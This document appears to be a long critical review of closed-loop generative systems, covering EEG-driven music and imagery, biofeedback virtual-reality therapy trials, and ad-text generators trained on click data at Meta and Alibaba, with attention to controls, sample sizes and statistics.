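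The loop performed well in the emotion task, where people told it what they thought, and only moderately in the task where it relied on their EEG. Li and colleagues argue that the stronger emotion result shows their framework is robust when the goal is clear. But because the tasks also differed in their feedback, that result is not evidence that the EEG version is robust.

### Learning to move the music

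Ehrlich's music system, described earlier, turns EEG into music that ranges from sad to happy. To check whether listeners heard the intended emotions, Ehrlich and colleagues first had 11 people rate their responses to 13 excerpts. The typical listener's ratings correlated at 0.74 with the setting for arousal (how activated a person feels) and 0.52 with the setting for valence (how pleasant the feeling is). The generator could therefore change arousal more reliably than valence, though people may have been rating how the music sounded rather than how they felt.

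Five other people, all men, then tried to control the music without being told how. All of them recalled emotional memories or imagined future events, and one also used a meditative state to make the music sadder. Three of the five succeeded in at least one direction, by a lenient statistical standard (*p* < 0.1).

The way the experiment assigned tasks makes even this result uncertain. Each trial began with 15 seconds of silence. If the average emotion score during the silence was below 0.5, the task was to make the music happier, and otherwise to make it sadder. A trial succeeded if the score then moved in the requested direction. But a fluctuating score that happens to be low will tend to be higher the next time. If a score wandered at random around 0.5, trials that began at 0.4 would rise by 0.1 on average, and a participant who ignored the instructions would appear to succeed. The problem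 is smaller when someone's score nearly always falls on the same side of 0.5, and in seven of the ten sessions the scores mostly fell on one side. Trials in which people did nothing would have shown how much of the change came from the participants' efforts.

The comparison was also between silence and music, so some of the change could be a reaction to the sound. Ehrlich and colleagues tried to separate the brain's effect on the music from the music's effect on the brain using Granger causality, which tests whether past values of one signal help to predict another. They applied it to the three people who had been most successful at making the music happier. Fast activity over the right front of the head both predicted changes in the music and was predicted by them, as expected in a two-way loop. However, the software had calculated the music's settings from overlapping stretches of the same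 EEG, so some of that predictive link was built in. Ehrlich and colleagues also could not rule out a contribution from muscle tension.

In the 2026 version with two electrodes, the emotion score did not distinguish attempts to feel happy from attempts to feel sad, but the system's design may have hidden a real effect. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues rescaled the signal to its lowest and highest values over the latest 20 seconds. If a person became happier and stayed that way, the rescaling would have tended to erase the change before the attempt ended. The 14-second silences between attempts may also have been too short, since recovering from an emotion can take two minutes or more.

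Some participants nevertheless reported that the music at times matched the emotion they were trying to feel. These reports had no systematic relationship to the signal. A person who is trying to feel sad will sometimes hear sad music by chance, and may remember it as a response to their emotion.

In both experiments, the listener was supposed to change the music. Ehrlich and colleagues hoped practising this would help people regulate their emotions, but neither experiment tested whether it did.

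### Music meant to move the listener

In *MindMelody* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the software is instead designed to change the listener's mood, and the listener only has to listen.

The system estimates valence and arousal from EEG and passes them to a language model, which consults about 1,000 notes drawn from guidelines on music therapy and research on musical emotion. The language model writes a plan that covers tempo, density, loudness and the intended emotional path. A music generator then uses the plan and the EEG estimates to produce a ten-second clip. Afterwards, the system measures the listener again and sets an intermediate goal for the next clip:

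next goal = current state + *α* × (final target − current state)

The equation expresses the iso principle. If the listener's valence is 0.4, the final target is 0.8 and *α* is 0.5, the target for the next clip is 0.6. If valence then reaches only 0.5, the target for the following clip is 0.65.

In a pilot experiment, each participant heard four kinds of music in random order, without knowing which was which. After each one, they rated from 1 to 5 how natural it sounded and how helpful it was. The system estimated the change in their valence and the distance between their arousal and the target.

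| Music | Naturalness | Helpfulness | Gain in valence | Distance from target arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playlist chosen by people | 4.34 | 4.01 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Generated from text only | 3.89 | 3.68 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Generated from text and fixed emotion values | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Full MindMelody system | 4.12 | 4.18 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The full system did best on everything except naturalness. Its lead over the playlist was 0.17 points for helpfulness and 0.04 for valence, both less than one standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many people took part, so readers cannot calculate how easily chance could have produced the differences in scores.

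Another weakness of the valence figures is that they come from EEG, which the system also uses to steer the music. If fast or loud music changes a listener's EEG in a way that the software misclassifies as happiness, the system will not detect the error, and the evaluation will count it as a success. This is a serious possibility because EEG models often perform little better than guessing on new people. The helpfulness ratings are more persuasive because they come from the listeners, who were not told which system they were hearing. However, the playlist sounded more natural, so some listeners may have guessed which music a machine had made.

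The playlist beat both simpler generators on every measure, so generating new music was not an advantage in itself. Unlike the version with fixed emotion values, the full system used live EEG and had finer control over how the music changed within a clip. Either difference could explain its better results.

### EmotivChat and the problem of a fair comparison

EmotivChat uses EEG to decide how an AI assistant should respond during creative work. In *Toward Emotion-Aware AI Agents*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Wei (2025) tested EmotivChat on two tasks and compared it with a version that did not adapt.

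In the first task, people designed a chair or a lamp with an image generator. Each new image filled the screen for five seconds while a 14-electrode headset recorded the user's EEG. The headset manufacturer's software converted the EEG into scores for excitement and interest. If excitement had risen by 10% since the previous image, the assistant kept its prompt and edited the part the user wanted to change. Otherwise it wrote a new prompt. A very high or very low interest score overrode the excitement rule, and in the first two rounds the assistant always explored new directions.

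The second task was brainstorming, for example about how to stay focused when working from home. The assistant listed the user's ideas and added a short message. If the user's stress score rose by 5%, the message offered sympathy and a small hint. If it fell by 5%, the message offered a light challenge. Otherwise, the message offered brief encouragement.

The control version had the same screens, timing and headset. It calculated the same EEG scores but ignored them and followed one fixed routine. The participants never saw their scores in either version. In pilot sessions, Wei had found that people changed their view of how they felt after seeing the headset's readings. Showing people their "stress level" can therefore alter the ratings that a researcher wants to use as a check.

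For the image task, Wei analysed 31 people with usable recordings. They rated images from the adaptive version 0.50 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.91) and found the process more efficient. Contrary to Wei's first prediction, the adaptive version did not raise average excitement measured by the headset. Excitement depended instead on session order, and was about six points higher (out of 100) in the second session than in the first.

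The interval around the 0.50 may be too narrow, because the published figures imply that the regression treated several hundred image ratings from only 31 people as independent.

In the brainstorming test, which had 29 people, Wei predicted that stress would be steadier with the adaptive version. It was slightly more variable, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.32). People tended to feel that they and the assistant worked better as a team with the adaptive version. Some found the assistant's hints inspiring and others found them abrupt.

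It is unclear whether EEG caused the better image ratings. Participants said that the adaptive version built on the previous image, while the control "jumped" and forgot earlier instructions. Those comments could describe the benefit of editing a prompt instead of applying one routine every time. An assistant that chose at random between editing and rewriting might have received the same praise. Wei's control used the same screens and headset but a different mixture of strategies.

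### A film that changes with the viewer's EEG

*Real-Time Neuro-Augmented Cinema via Generative AI* (2024), by Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, describes a system that alters an existing film while someone watches it. The software measures how varied the last three seconds of EEG are by calculating how far a compression algorithm could shrink them, then compares the result with the viewer's running average. A diffusion model repaints each frame according to one of two prompts, which the viewer chooses beforehand to suit the film. The system uses the first prompt when the EEG is less varied than average and the second when it is more varied. The further the measurement is from the average, the stronger the change to the frame.

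This is a closed loop with a generator, fast enough to work on moving pictures. It has no target state for the viewer. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues present it as a proof of principle and report no participants or outcome data. It is therefore unknown whether the altered film changes the viewer's EEG enough to affect what the system generates next.

### How to isolate the effect of feedback

Suppose half an hour with an adaptive music system raises people's mood by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three comparisons could show where that increase comes from.

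*Yoked feedback*, here music that the system made for somebody else, might raise mood by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.03 of the effect would then depend on the system responding to the listener. But someone else's music may also suit the listener less well. Playing people a recording of their own earlier session would keep their taste constant and remove only the match in timing between the music and their responses, though they would be hearing the music for a second time.

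Yoking is harder in neurofeedback than in studies that only ask people to listen, because someone trying to control the music has more reason to notice that their efforts have no effect. If they notice, they may become discouraged, which would make the real loop look better than it is.

*The same content without feedback* is a fixed sequence prepared in advance, perhaps from the pieces that worked best on average. It tests whether measuring people helps enough to justify the effort, since a company or clinic could play such a sequence without a headset. Kondoh's playlist study and the breathing experiment by Leslie and colleagues both included this kind of condition. A period without any content is also useful because it shows the effect of time and rest. If mood rises by 0.05 in silence, they account for that much of the increase.

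*Blinded outcome measures* keep expectations out of the result. Neither the participants nor the people who collect the ratings should know which version is running. The outcome should also be something the loop does not use as feedback. It could be mood ratings for a loop that steers by EEG, for example, or a behavioural test for one that steers by ratings.

| Study | Yoked feedback | Similar content without live feedback | Blinded outcome that the loop did not use |
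|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, emotion task | No | No | No: the ratings were the feedback |
| Li and colleagues, matching task | No | No | Partly: separate ratings, but no second condition to conceal |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Partly: other generated music and a playlist | Yes for ratings, no for valence |
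| Wei | No | Partly: EEG ignored, but one fixed routine | Partly: ratings with identical screens |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | No | No | No outcome data |

None of these studies used yoked feedback, although Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend it for future work. In some cases it would take little effort. Wei's control version could have followed the sequence of EEG labels recorded from another participant, giving both groups a similar mixture of editing and rewriting. MindPilot already has a mode that only selects existing photographs, so the same experiment could also test whether generating images helps.

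The main obstacle is the number of participants. In the music example, suppose the difference between the real and yoked sessions varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.15. An experiment would then need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.03 that comes from feedback. With ten people, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more, which is as large as the whole effect.

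## Trials of therapeutic use

Researchers have tried responsive music and virtual reality on people with depression, anxiety, pain and epilepsy. Most of these trials are about as small as the laboratory experiments. The 21 music studies in Jin's October 2026 review had at least 1,005 participants, but 500 of them were in one study, and the median study had 22. Using GRADE, a standard four-level scale in medicine, Jin rated the certainty of the evidence for every type of outcome "very low", the lowest level.

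Eight of the studies included a comparison that could separate the algorithm's effect from that of music in general, and the results favoured the algorithm in all eight.

| Comparison in Jin's review | Participants | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Music made from the listener's own EEG, against preferred music and silence | 70 | The personal match or the new material |
| Songs ranked most nostalgic for the listener, against songs ranked least nostalgic | 33 | The choice of songs |
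| Noise level tied to the listener's own alpha waves, against random feedback | 10 | Live feedback |
| Music driven by the listener's EEG, against ordinary listening | 16 | Live feedback |
| A generator that follows the listener's estimated emotion, against the same generator without that input | 20 | Live feedback |
| A beat matched to the listener's footsteps, against a random playlist | 10 to 119 per experiment | Live feedback |
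| Music made from EEG recorded during gaming, against ordinary music and silence | 75 | The EEG-derived material |
| Music generated to fit road conditions, against fixed music and silence | Not reported | Generation or live adaptation |

### Why eight out of eight is weak evidence

A unanimous result from eight studies is less convincing if the studies measured several outcomes or if some completed studies never reached the review. If each study had a single outcome, chosen in advance, and no studies were missing, an algorithm with no effect would have a 1 in 256 chance of eight favourable results. If each study instead measured five unrelated outcomes and the algorithm affected none of them, at least one outcome would favour the algorithm in 97% of studies, and there would be a 78% chance of at least one favourable outcome in all eight.

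The eight results also support different claims. For example, evidence that runners fall into step with a beat does not make it more likely that EEG-derived music relieves fatigue. No independent team has replicated any of the specific findings.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than the tally implies. The nostalgia study compared the system's selections with the music it ranked least suitable, so the result shows that the ranking worked but not that it beats a good ordinary playlist. The study of EEG-driven music tested 16 workers with stress complaints, with and without live feedback. *Music in the loop* (Sayal, Direito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 15 neurofeedback studies that involved music, reports that the workers' psychological test results improved in both conditions. The reviewers found no statistical comparison between the two.

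Jin screened the studies alone, which makes omissions more likely. A double-blind trial by Sayal and colleagues appears to meet Jin's criteria but is not among the 21 studies. It involved 12 elite gymnasts. In the alpha group, the gymnasts' favourite music sounded thin when their alpha activity was low and full when it was high, while a control group trained random beta activity. Alpha power did not rise significantly more in the alpha group than in the control group. Kondoh's playlist experiment, in which live updates brought no significant benefit, is also absent, though Jin may have excluded it because its main outcome was a rating. If Jin had included either study, the results would probably not have been unanimous.

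### Making noise disappear with alpha waves

*Musical Auditory Alpha Wave Neurofeedback* (Takabatake, Kunii and colleagues, 2021) is the best test of live feedback among the eight. Ten doctors from a neurosurgery department, all men in their thirties, closed their eyes and listened to Bach's "Air on the G String" with white noise over it. A headband measured their alpha power, and the noise grew quieter as it rose. The doctors tried to make the noise as quiet as possible.

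In the control condition, the noise followed a random mixture of other people's EEG, which is close to a yoked control. The doctors did not know which version they were hearing, although Jin states at one point that no study blinded its participants.

Everyone tried each version for 16 days, spread over four to six weeks. Five men started with real feedback and five with random feedback. In the second half of each period, alpha power was higher with real feedback (*p* = 0.038). The difference was statistically significant among the men who started with real feedback but not among the others, whose alpha power drifted down in both periods. Takabatake and colleagues suggest that two months of the same tune may have reduced their motivation.

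Short-term memory improved more in the six men whose alpha power had risen during real feedback than in the four whose alpha power had not (*p* = 0.055, which passed the team's lenient threshold of 0.1). This does not show that the feedback improved memory, because something else, such as better sleep during those weeks, might have increased alpha power and improved memory in the same men. The team does not report how memory gains after real feedback compared with those after random feedback, which would be a more relevant test.

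Feedback may also make alpha activity decline more slowly instead of raising it. Biswas and Ray (2019), in *Alpha Neurofeedback Has a Positive Effect*, gave each participant true, false and neutral feedback through sound. Among participants whose alpha power fell during a trial, true feedback helped sustain it better than false feedback did.

How researchers clean EEG data can also affect such results. In *The Effect of Alpha Neurofeedback Training with Auditory Feedback on Cognitive Control* (2026), the groups' recordings differed in quality, and the people who removed artefacts knew which group each recording came from.

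### Music made from a listener's own EEG

*Brain-Wave Music* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personalised music could protect people against anxiety. The system was open-loop. It recorded ten minutes of resting EEG and turned the height, period and power of the waves into pitch, rhythm and loudness.

On the first day, 70 healthy people did a task designed to make them anxious. A red cross on a screen meant that a scream would probably follow, and a green cross meant that none would. The next day, 30 of them heard ten minutes of music made from their own EEG, 20 heard music in a genre they liked, and 20 sat in silence. All three groups then repeated the task.

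In the EEG-music group, the task raised anxiety less on the second day than on the first (*t* = 2.377, *p* < 0.05). Neither of the other groups changed significantly. However, Yang and colleagues tested each group separately and report no direct comparison of the anxiety changes between groups. The difference in group size matters here. With the same average improvement and the same spread, a group of 20 would have produced

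*t* = 2.377 × √(20/30) = 1.94

which falls short of the 2.09 needed for significance. The other two groups could therefore have improved just as much and still have counted as unchanged. Some improvement in every group would be unsurprising, because people had heard the screams before.

The comparison with preferred music was also less demanding than it could have been, because participants had chosen only a genre, from options such as classical, pop and folk, rather than their favourite songs. Jin nevertheless describes such music as well matched to the individual by construction.

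Participants in the experiment did not know the music came from their EEG, and all groups received the same instructions, which limits the role of expectation. But no group heard music made from another person's EEG, so the experiment cannot show whether using the listener's own EEG matters.

The usual rationale for the method does not settle this either. *Brain‐Wave Music Enhances Inhibitory Control Performance* (2026) points to a statistical pattern that EEG and music share, in which the power *S* at frequency *f* follows

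*S*(*f*) ~ 1/*f*^β

so that slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. If everybody's EEG has roughly this pattern, it might explain why EEG can make listenable music, but not why people should benefit more from their own.

### Depression, epilepsy and sleep

*Musical neurofeedback for treating depression in elderly people* (Ramirez, Palencia-Lefler and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial with ten people, average age 84, at a home for the elderly in Barcelona. All had a primary complaint of depression. Participants listened to pieces they liked, such as tangos and Tchaikovsky waltzes, for 15 minutes twice a week over five weeks. The ratio of beta to alpha power at the front of the head controlled the loudness, and the difference in alpha power between the right and left sides controlled the tempo. The researchers encouraged participants to make the music louder and faster so that it sounded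 happier.

Four people left the study because of illness. Six completed a depression questionnaire before and after the sessions, and their scores improved by an average of 17.2%. One of these six had scored in the non-depressed range at the start. Without her, the average improvement was 20.6%.

The study had no control group or follow-up. Favourite music and two extra appointments a week could both improve the mood of someone in a care home, even if the EEG did not influence the music. The difference between right and left alpha power also moved in the hoped-for direction, but Sayal and colleagues note that this measure has very low reproducibility and limited value for diagnosing depression.

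The result Jin considers closest to a clinical outcome comes from 19 children with epilepsy. Software chose music to match EEG from the healthier side of each child's brain, and the children heard it all night for three weeks. Abnormal spikes in their EEG fell by 28%. Expectation is a less likely explanation here than in a study of mood ratings, because the children were asleep and weren't reporting the outcome themselves. But the study had no control group, and families may have joined when the condition was unusually bad, in which case some improvement would probably have followed anyway.

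A change in a measured variable can be hard to interpret. In one sleep study, 33 young adults heard either white noise or one of two kinds of music made from sleep EEG. Delta power, a measure of slow brain waves, fell in the group whose music came from deep-sleep recordings, and the researchers concluded that the music might improve sleep. Two other scientists replied in the same journal that less delta power in deep sleep more plausibly indicates worse sleep. Jin does not count the delta result as a benefit.

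### Virtual reality that responds to the body

Exposure therapy has patients face something they fear, in a controlled way, until it frightens them less. Virtual reality can simulate what they fear, such as a spider, an aeroplane or an audience. *A Predictive and Adaptive Virtual Exposure Framework for Spider Fear* (2025) reports that, in earlier randomised trials, automated programs reduced the fear of heights and did no worse than a session with real spiders. The paper presents its own system, which also responds to the patient's physiological signals, as an addition to that work. The use of these signals therefore has to improve on a treatment that can already work without them.

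In *Personalized Virtual Reality Human-Computer Interaction for Psychiatric and Neurological Illnesses*, Kritikos, Alevizopoulos and Koutsouris (2021) argue that a fixed simulation may overwhelm one patient and barely affect another. They describe an environment that instead changes with the patient's skin conductance.

*Augmenting self-guided virtual-reality exposure therapy for social anxiety with biofeedback* (Premkumar, Heym and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a simpler loop, in which participants saw their own readings. The researchers randomly assigned 73 socially anxious people to virtual exposure with or without feedback. In each of three sessions, participants gave a 20-minute speech to a virtual audience. Inside the virtual lecture hall, the feedback group saw their heart rate and a measure of frontal alpha asymmetry, and tried to lower their arousal.

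In both groups, fear of public speaking had improved by the end of treatment, and general social anxiety had improved a month later. Self-rated arousal fell more in the feedback group. This is weak evidence of relief, because the scale defined arousal as feeling vigorous, lively, energetic and alert, and anxiety had a separate scale. Participants also knew they were supposed to lower their arousal, which may have influenced their ratings.

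Only 25 people in each group completed all three sessions. The trial also had no untreated group, so it can't show how much of the groups' shared improvement came from exposure and how much came from time or from answering questionnaires repeatedly.

Earlier results are similarly modest. Premkumar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of virtual reality therapy with biofeedback in which five of seven studies found significant reductions. The average effect was 0.28 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.45 for heart rate. Most of the studies used only one session. Another analysis they cite found that biofeedback for anxiety disorders did better than a waiting list but worse than active comparison treatments.

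*Media-Dependent Effects in Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback* (2025) describes a study of biofeedback for pain in 27 people having knee replacements. Nine learned to change the variation in time between their heartbeats using feedback in a virtual nature scene, nine used feedback on an ordinary screen, and nine had no feedback. Both kinds of feedback slowed breathing compared with no feedback, and pain and anxiety scores fell. Virtual reality gave patients a stronger sense of being in another place, but groups of nine are too small to show whether that helped.

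Virtual scenes may be no better than imagined ones for treating anxiety. In *Virtual Reality and Relaxation for the Treatment of Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (2025), patients practised relaxation either in virtual environments or with mental imagery. Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them.

Programs built on language models can also respond to what a patient says. *Harnessing large language models in virtual CBT for university students' academic anxiety* (2026) reports a randomised trial of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that combined a language model with virtual reality. Students' average heart rate fell by 6.2 beats a minute more than with minimal support, compared with 7.4 for traditional CBT. The difference of 1.2 between the two treatments was not significant, but its 95% interval ran from −1.0 to 3.4, so the new version could be slightly better or noticeably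 worse at lowering heart rate. Heart rate is also only a proxy for anxiety about exams.

Randomised results are much harder to find for scenes that adjust themselves to bodily signals. *VRSPi* (2026) describes a step toward such a system for spider phobia, tested on 21 people without a clinical phobia. *Cognitive behavioral therapy with adaptive virtual reality exposure*, a 2022 plan for a randomised trial, describes the effect of adaptive scenes in therapy as largely unexplored. In the planned trial, a therapist adjusts the scenes and can consult the patient's skin conductance and heart rate.

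That trial compares adaptive virtual exposure with real-life exposure, so a difference in outcomes could come from either the virtual reality or the adaptation. *Study protocol for a randomized clinical pilot trial* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison for people who hear distressing voices. Both groups confront a virtual figure that represents the voice, but only one receives heart-rate feedback. A possible weakness is the 15-second baseline recording, which captures only about 18 heartbeats at 70 beats a minute.

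### A scene made from a brain recording

*Changes in negative affect and resting-state EEG power* (Cen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study of generative art in which software turned the EEG of 30 healthy students into virtual landscapes. The software replaced every value above the average for that second with a 1 and every value below it with a 0. It then split the digits wherever three zeros appeared in a row, so 0110001011 would become 011 and 1011. It looked up each piece in a dictionary modelled on Morse code, which gave a letter if it contained that piece. The letters served as a prompt for an image generator, which typically produced clouds, abstract buildings or surreal landscapes.

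Each student spent about five minutes in the resulting scene. Scores for negative feelings fell from 18.0 to 14.9 on a scale from 10 to 50, while positive feelings hardly changed. Some EEG measures fell too, but signal quality was lower in the second recording, and those changes did not reliably correlate with the changes in mood.

The system generated a personalised scene, but it was open-loop. The conversion did not preserve any emotional meaning in the EEG, and Cen and colleagues did not intend it to. But students knew that the scene came from their own brain activity, which may have made it feel personally meaningful.

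The study had no control group. Students also put the EEG cap back on and sat quietly for about three minutes before completing the second questionnaire, so rest may account for part of the change. Cen and colleagues propose comparing scenes made from a person's own EEG with scenes made from someone else's EEG or from random signals, and varying what participants believe about the source. If people who wrongly believed that a scene came from their own EEG benefited just as much, the belief would matter more than the EEG data.

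### What should happen when the feedback stops

A responsive system might help by providing content that suits the person better, teaching them to control a bodily response, distracting them, or raising their expectation of improvement. These explanations imply different outcomes when the feedback stops.

| Explanation | A recording secretly replaces live feedback | The patient no longer has the device |
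|---|---|---|
| Better-matched content | Benefit shrinks if the recording suits the patient less | Benefit fades once the content stops |
| Learned self-regulation | Further learning slows or stops | The patient can still produce the response |
| Distraction | Little changes if the recording is equally absorbing | Benefit fades quickly |
| Expectation | Little changes unless the patient notices | Benefit may last as long as the belief does |

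These explanations can also combine. A calmer patient may find it easier to practise a skill, for example, and early success may raise expectations.

The alpha-wave trial gives weak evidence of learning. In the five doctors who started with real feedback, alpha power kept rising for a while after they switched to random feedback, then fell. Takabatake and colleagues think the men may have carried over a strategy they had learned, but with only five people, ordinary fluctuation could produce the same pattern. Sayal and colleagues also note that some neurofeedback participants never seem to gain control of their brain activity.

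In the public-speaking trial, general social anxiety had improved a month later both with and without biofeedback. This is better explained by exposure itself, or by time, than by participants learning from the readings. None of the studies in Jin's review followed participants for long after treatment, so they can't show whether a benefit lasts.

For a more direct test, researchers could bring patients back after a month, attach the sensors and ask them to lower their arousal without feedback. If live feedback teaches a skill, patients who trained with it should do better than those who trained with recordings. Researchers would still need to measure symptoms separately, because a patient could learn to slow their heart and remain just as afraid of public speaking.

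### Side effects, avoidance and dependence

Virtual reality can cause nausea and dizziness. *Prediction of Specific Anxiety Symptoms and Virtual Reality Sickness* (2022) describes an attempt to predict sickness and anxiety symptoms from bodily signals recorded during treatment for social anxiety. If the two problems affect the same signals, a controller could mistake nausea for fear and change the virtual audience when the patient needs to take off the headset.

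Another risk is giving the system the wrong goal for exposure therapy. A controller rewarded only for a low heart rate would do best by never showing a patient the virtual spider they fear. Switching to a calmer scene when a patient's heart races is sensible during a relaxation exercise, but removing the spider during exposure therapy may teach the patient to escape, even though it brings relief. Premkumar and colleagues explain that avoidance can give anxious people a sense of control, which encourages more avoidance.

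Techniques that help patients stay calm could have a similar drawback. *Diaphragmatic breathing during virtual reality exposure therapy for aviophobia* (2017) examines whether breathing exercises help people cope with a fear of flying or help them avoid it. Researchers randomly assigned patients to virtual flights with or without the exercises, then tested them on more flights a week later and followed up after a year. A trial of biofeedback could use the same schedule but remove the feedback from the later flights. If patients who had trained with feedback then became more frightened than those who had trained without it, they had probably come to depend on it.

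### When the patient and the clinician want different things

Participants in the Barcelona study chose the songs, but Ramirez and colleagues designed the system to treat both higher arousal and more pleasant feelings as part of feeling better. An 84-year-old who wanted to feel peaceful would have had a different goal from the one built into the system.

Exposure therapy makes such disagreements more likely because patients are asked to stay in situations they want to leave. A therapist can discuss this with the patient and change the plan, whereas an automatic system follows preset thresholds. Patients should therefore know before they start what the system will try to change and which readings will make the scene harder. They also need to be able to stop the system regardless of the sensor readings.

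Sensors can also give patients less control over what their therapist knows. *Cognitive behavioral therapy with adaptive virtual reality exposure* lists the difficulty of masking bodily reactions as an advantage. A therapist could use the readings to notice distress that a polite patient hides, but could also trust a misleading reading over the patient's own account. In the planned trial for people who hear voices, patients and therapists both see the feedback, so patients can at least question it.

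Full disclosure to participants can sometimes weaken an experiment. Yang and colleagues did not tell participants where the music came from, and the workers in the stress study did not know that their brain activity affected what they heard. Withholding this information reduces the influence of expectation, but it also keeps people from deciding whether they want a system to respond to their EEG. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by telling participants that some sessions will use live feedback and others a recording, without saying which.

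Sayal and colleagues describe a study of three people with severe brain injuries who were awake but unresponsive. A system played their favourite songs, chosen by close relatives, whenever the ratio of theta to beta activity in their EEG fell below a threshold. The ratio fell during the treatment period in two of the three patients. Nobody could ask the patients whether they wanted to hear the songs on this basis.

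## Deployed systems that learn from clicks and viewing

Commercial platforms can test behavioural loops on far more people than any of the therapeutic trials included. Since 2024, Facebook and the Chinese shopping company Alibaba have used records of people's clicks to train text generators and tested them on live traffic.

### How Facebook turned clicks into a reward

Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types in an advertisement, and a language model suggests other wordings. The advertiser can ignore the suggestions, edit them or pick some to run, up to five versions in all. Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

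The tool's first model, released in November 2023, imitated a set of curated examples. It had learned to shorten a text or turn it into a question, but not whether doing so made anyone click. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta added that information in three steps:

1. *Collect pairs.* Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same advertisement, keeping the image, title and targeting unchanged. The team took pairs of these texts and labelled the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred.
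2. *Train a reward model.* This model gives every text a score. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of text A beating text B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning.
3. *Train the writer.* The language model writes texts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely.

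In the third step, the writer maximises

score − *β* × (difference from the original model) − *α* × length

where *β* and *α* set the strength of two penalties. The first keeps the writer close to the model it started from, which limits its scope for strange texts that happen to score well. The team added the second because the writer tended to produce texts that were too long.

The resulting model, called AdLlama, learned from clicks on past advertisements in a single round of training. Clicks on its own texts did not train it further, so it made only one pass through a slow feedback loop. The delivery system that chose among the texts, however, responded to clicks continuously.

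### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to AdLlama or to an improved version of the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations during the test. Both groups had an AI writer, so the experiment measured the effect of training on clicks but did not compare AI with human copywriters.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (*p* = 0.03). The rate rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks for every thousand times an advertisement appeared. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be negligible or twice the estimate. Other statistical models gave similar results. Total clicks per advertiser rose, while the number of times the advertisements appeared did not change detectably.

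Advertisers also created more variations with AdLlama, 19.9 on average compared with 16.8, without creating more advertisements. The extra clicks may therefore have come from better texts, from the delivery system having more texts to choose from, or both. An advertiser who tries four texts instead of three can expect the best one to get more clicks, even if the texts are no better on average. Meta would have had to give both groups the same number of variations to separate these effects.

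Meta did not report whether the extra clicks led to more purchases. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, acknowledge that click-through rate is usually a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to be a convenient training signal. They did not measure how viewers felt about the advertisements or whether anyone regretted clicking.

The design would have made those effects hard to find in any case. Meta randomised advertisers rather than viewers, so the same viewer could see an AdLlama text for shoes and then an imitation model's text for insurance, and a survey of viewers would have had no clean comparison group. The test also can't show what would happen if every advertiser used AdLlama. If people have limited time for advertisements, some of the extra clicks may have been taken from other advertisers, and the gain would then be smaller if all of them used it.

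### Noisy clicks at Alibaba

Alibaba's system comes closer to a continuing loop, because shoppers' clicks on machine-written titles help train the next version of the model that writes them. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* that the first attempt failed. They trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had a higher click-through rate than the human-written one. In tests, the model's new titles beat human-written ones only 42.1% of the time.

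They concluded that many of the winning titles had won by luck. A title with a true click-through rate of 3% gets three clicks in 100 views on average, but it could easily get anywhere from none to six. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Models trained on products with more than 500 views were right 57.6% of the time.

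The team made two changes. To get more varied candidates, they had the model imitate the style of a different successful title each time. They also gave a pair more weight in training if the winner had won by a wide margin, and halved the weight if the same title did not also win in a second group of shoppers shown the same titles under the same conditions.

Alibaba has used the revised system since late 2024. Compared with human-written titles, it raised the click-through rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. These gains are smaller than Facebook's 6.7%, but Meta compared AdLlama with a weaker model rather than with human writing.

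### The same method for pictures

*CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to images. A reward model learns from shoppers' clicks and then guides the training of a system that generates advertising pictures.

*Evolving Creatives with Clicks* (2026) describes a system that learns which edits to an existing picture should attract more clicks. The team extracted 51 visual attributes from more than 550,000 online advertising images and found that 28 of them were statistically related to click-through rate. A model first learns to suggest edits to those attributes, then trains on real click records to favour the edits that tend to increase clicks.

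An attribute of a picture can correlate with clicks without causing them. If sellers of cheap, popular goods prefer bright backgrounds, bright pictures will get more clicks even if the brightness has no effect. Live comparisons of edited and unedited pictures of the same product can remove this problem.

### Why the loops learn from crowds

All of these systems pool the responses of many people, because one person would take too long to provide enough data. Suppose a company is comparing two texts whose true click-through rates are 3.1% and 3.3%, as in the Facebook test. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would have to show each text about 120,000 times. A single viewer who saw 50 advertisements a day, all of them one of these two texts, would need 13 years to see them that often.

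A viewer's own clicks can still help if the company interprets them using what it has learned from other people. One compromise is to generate content for groups. *One Size, Many Fits* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used data on 40 million users of JD.com, another Chinese shopping company, to form about 600,000 groups. The groups depend on the product, because people who want the same kind of picture for a phone may want different ones for shoes. In the paper's examples, shoppers were grouped by gender for phones and by age for shoes.

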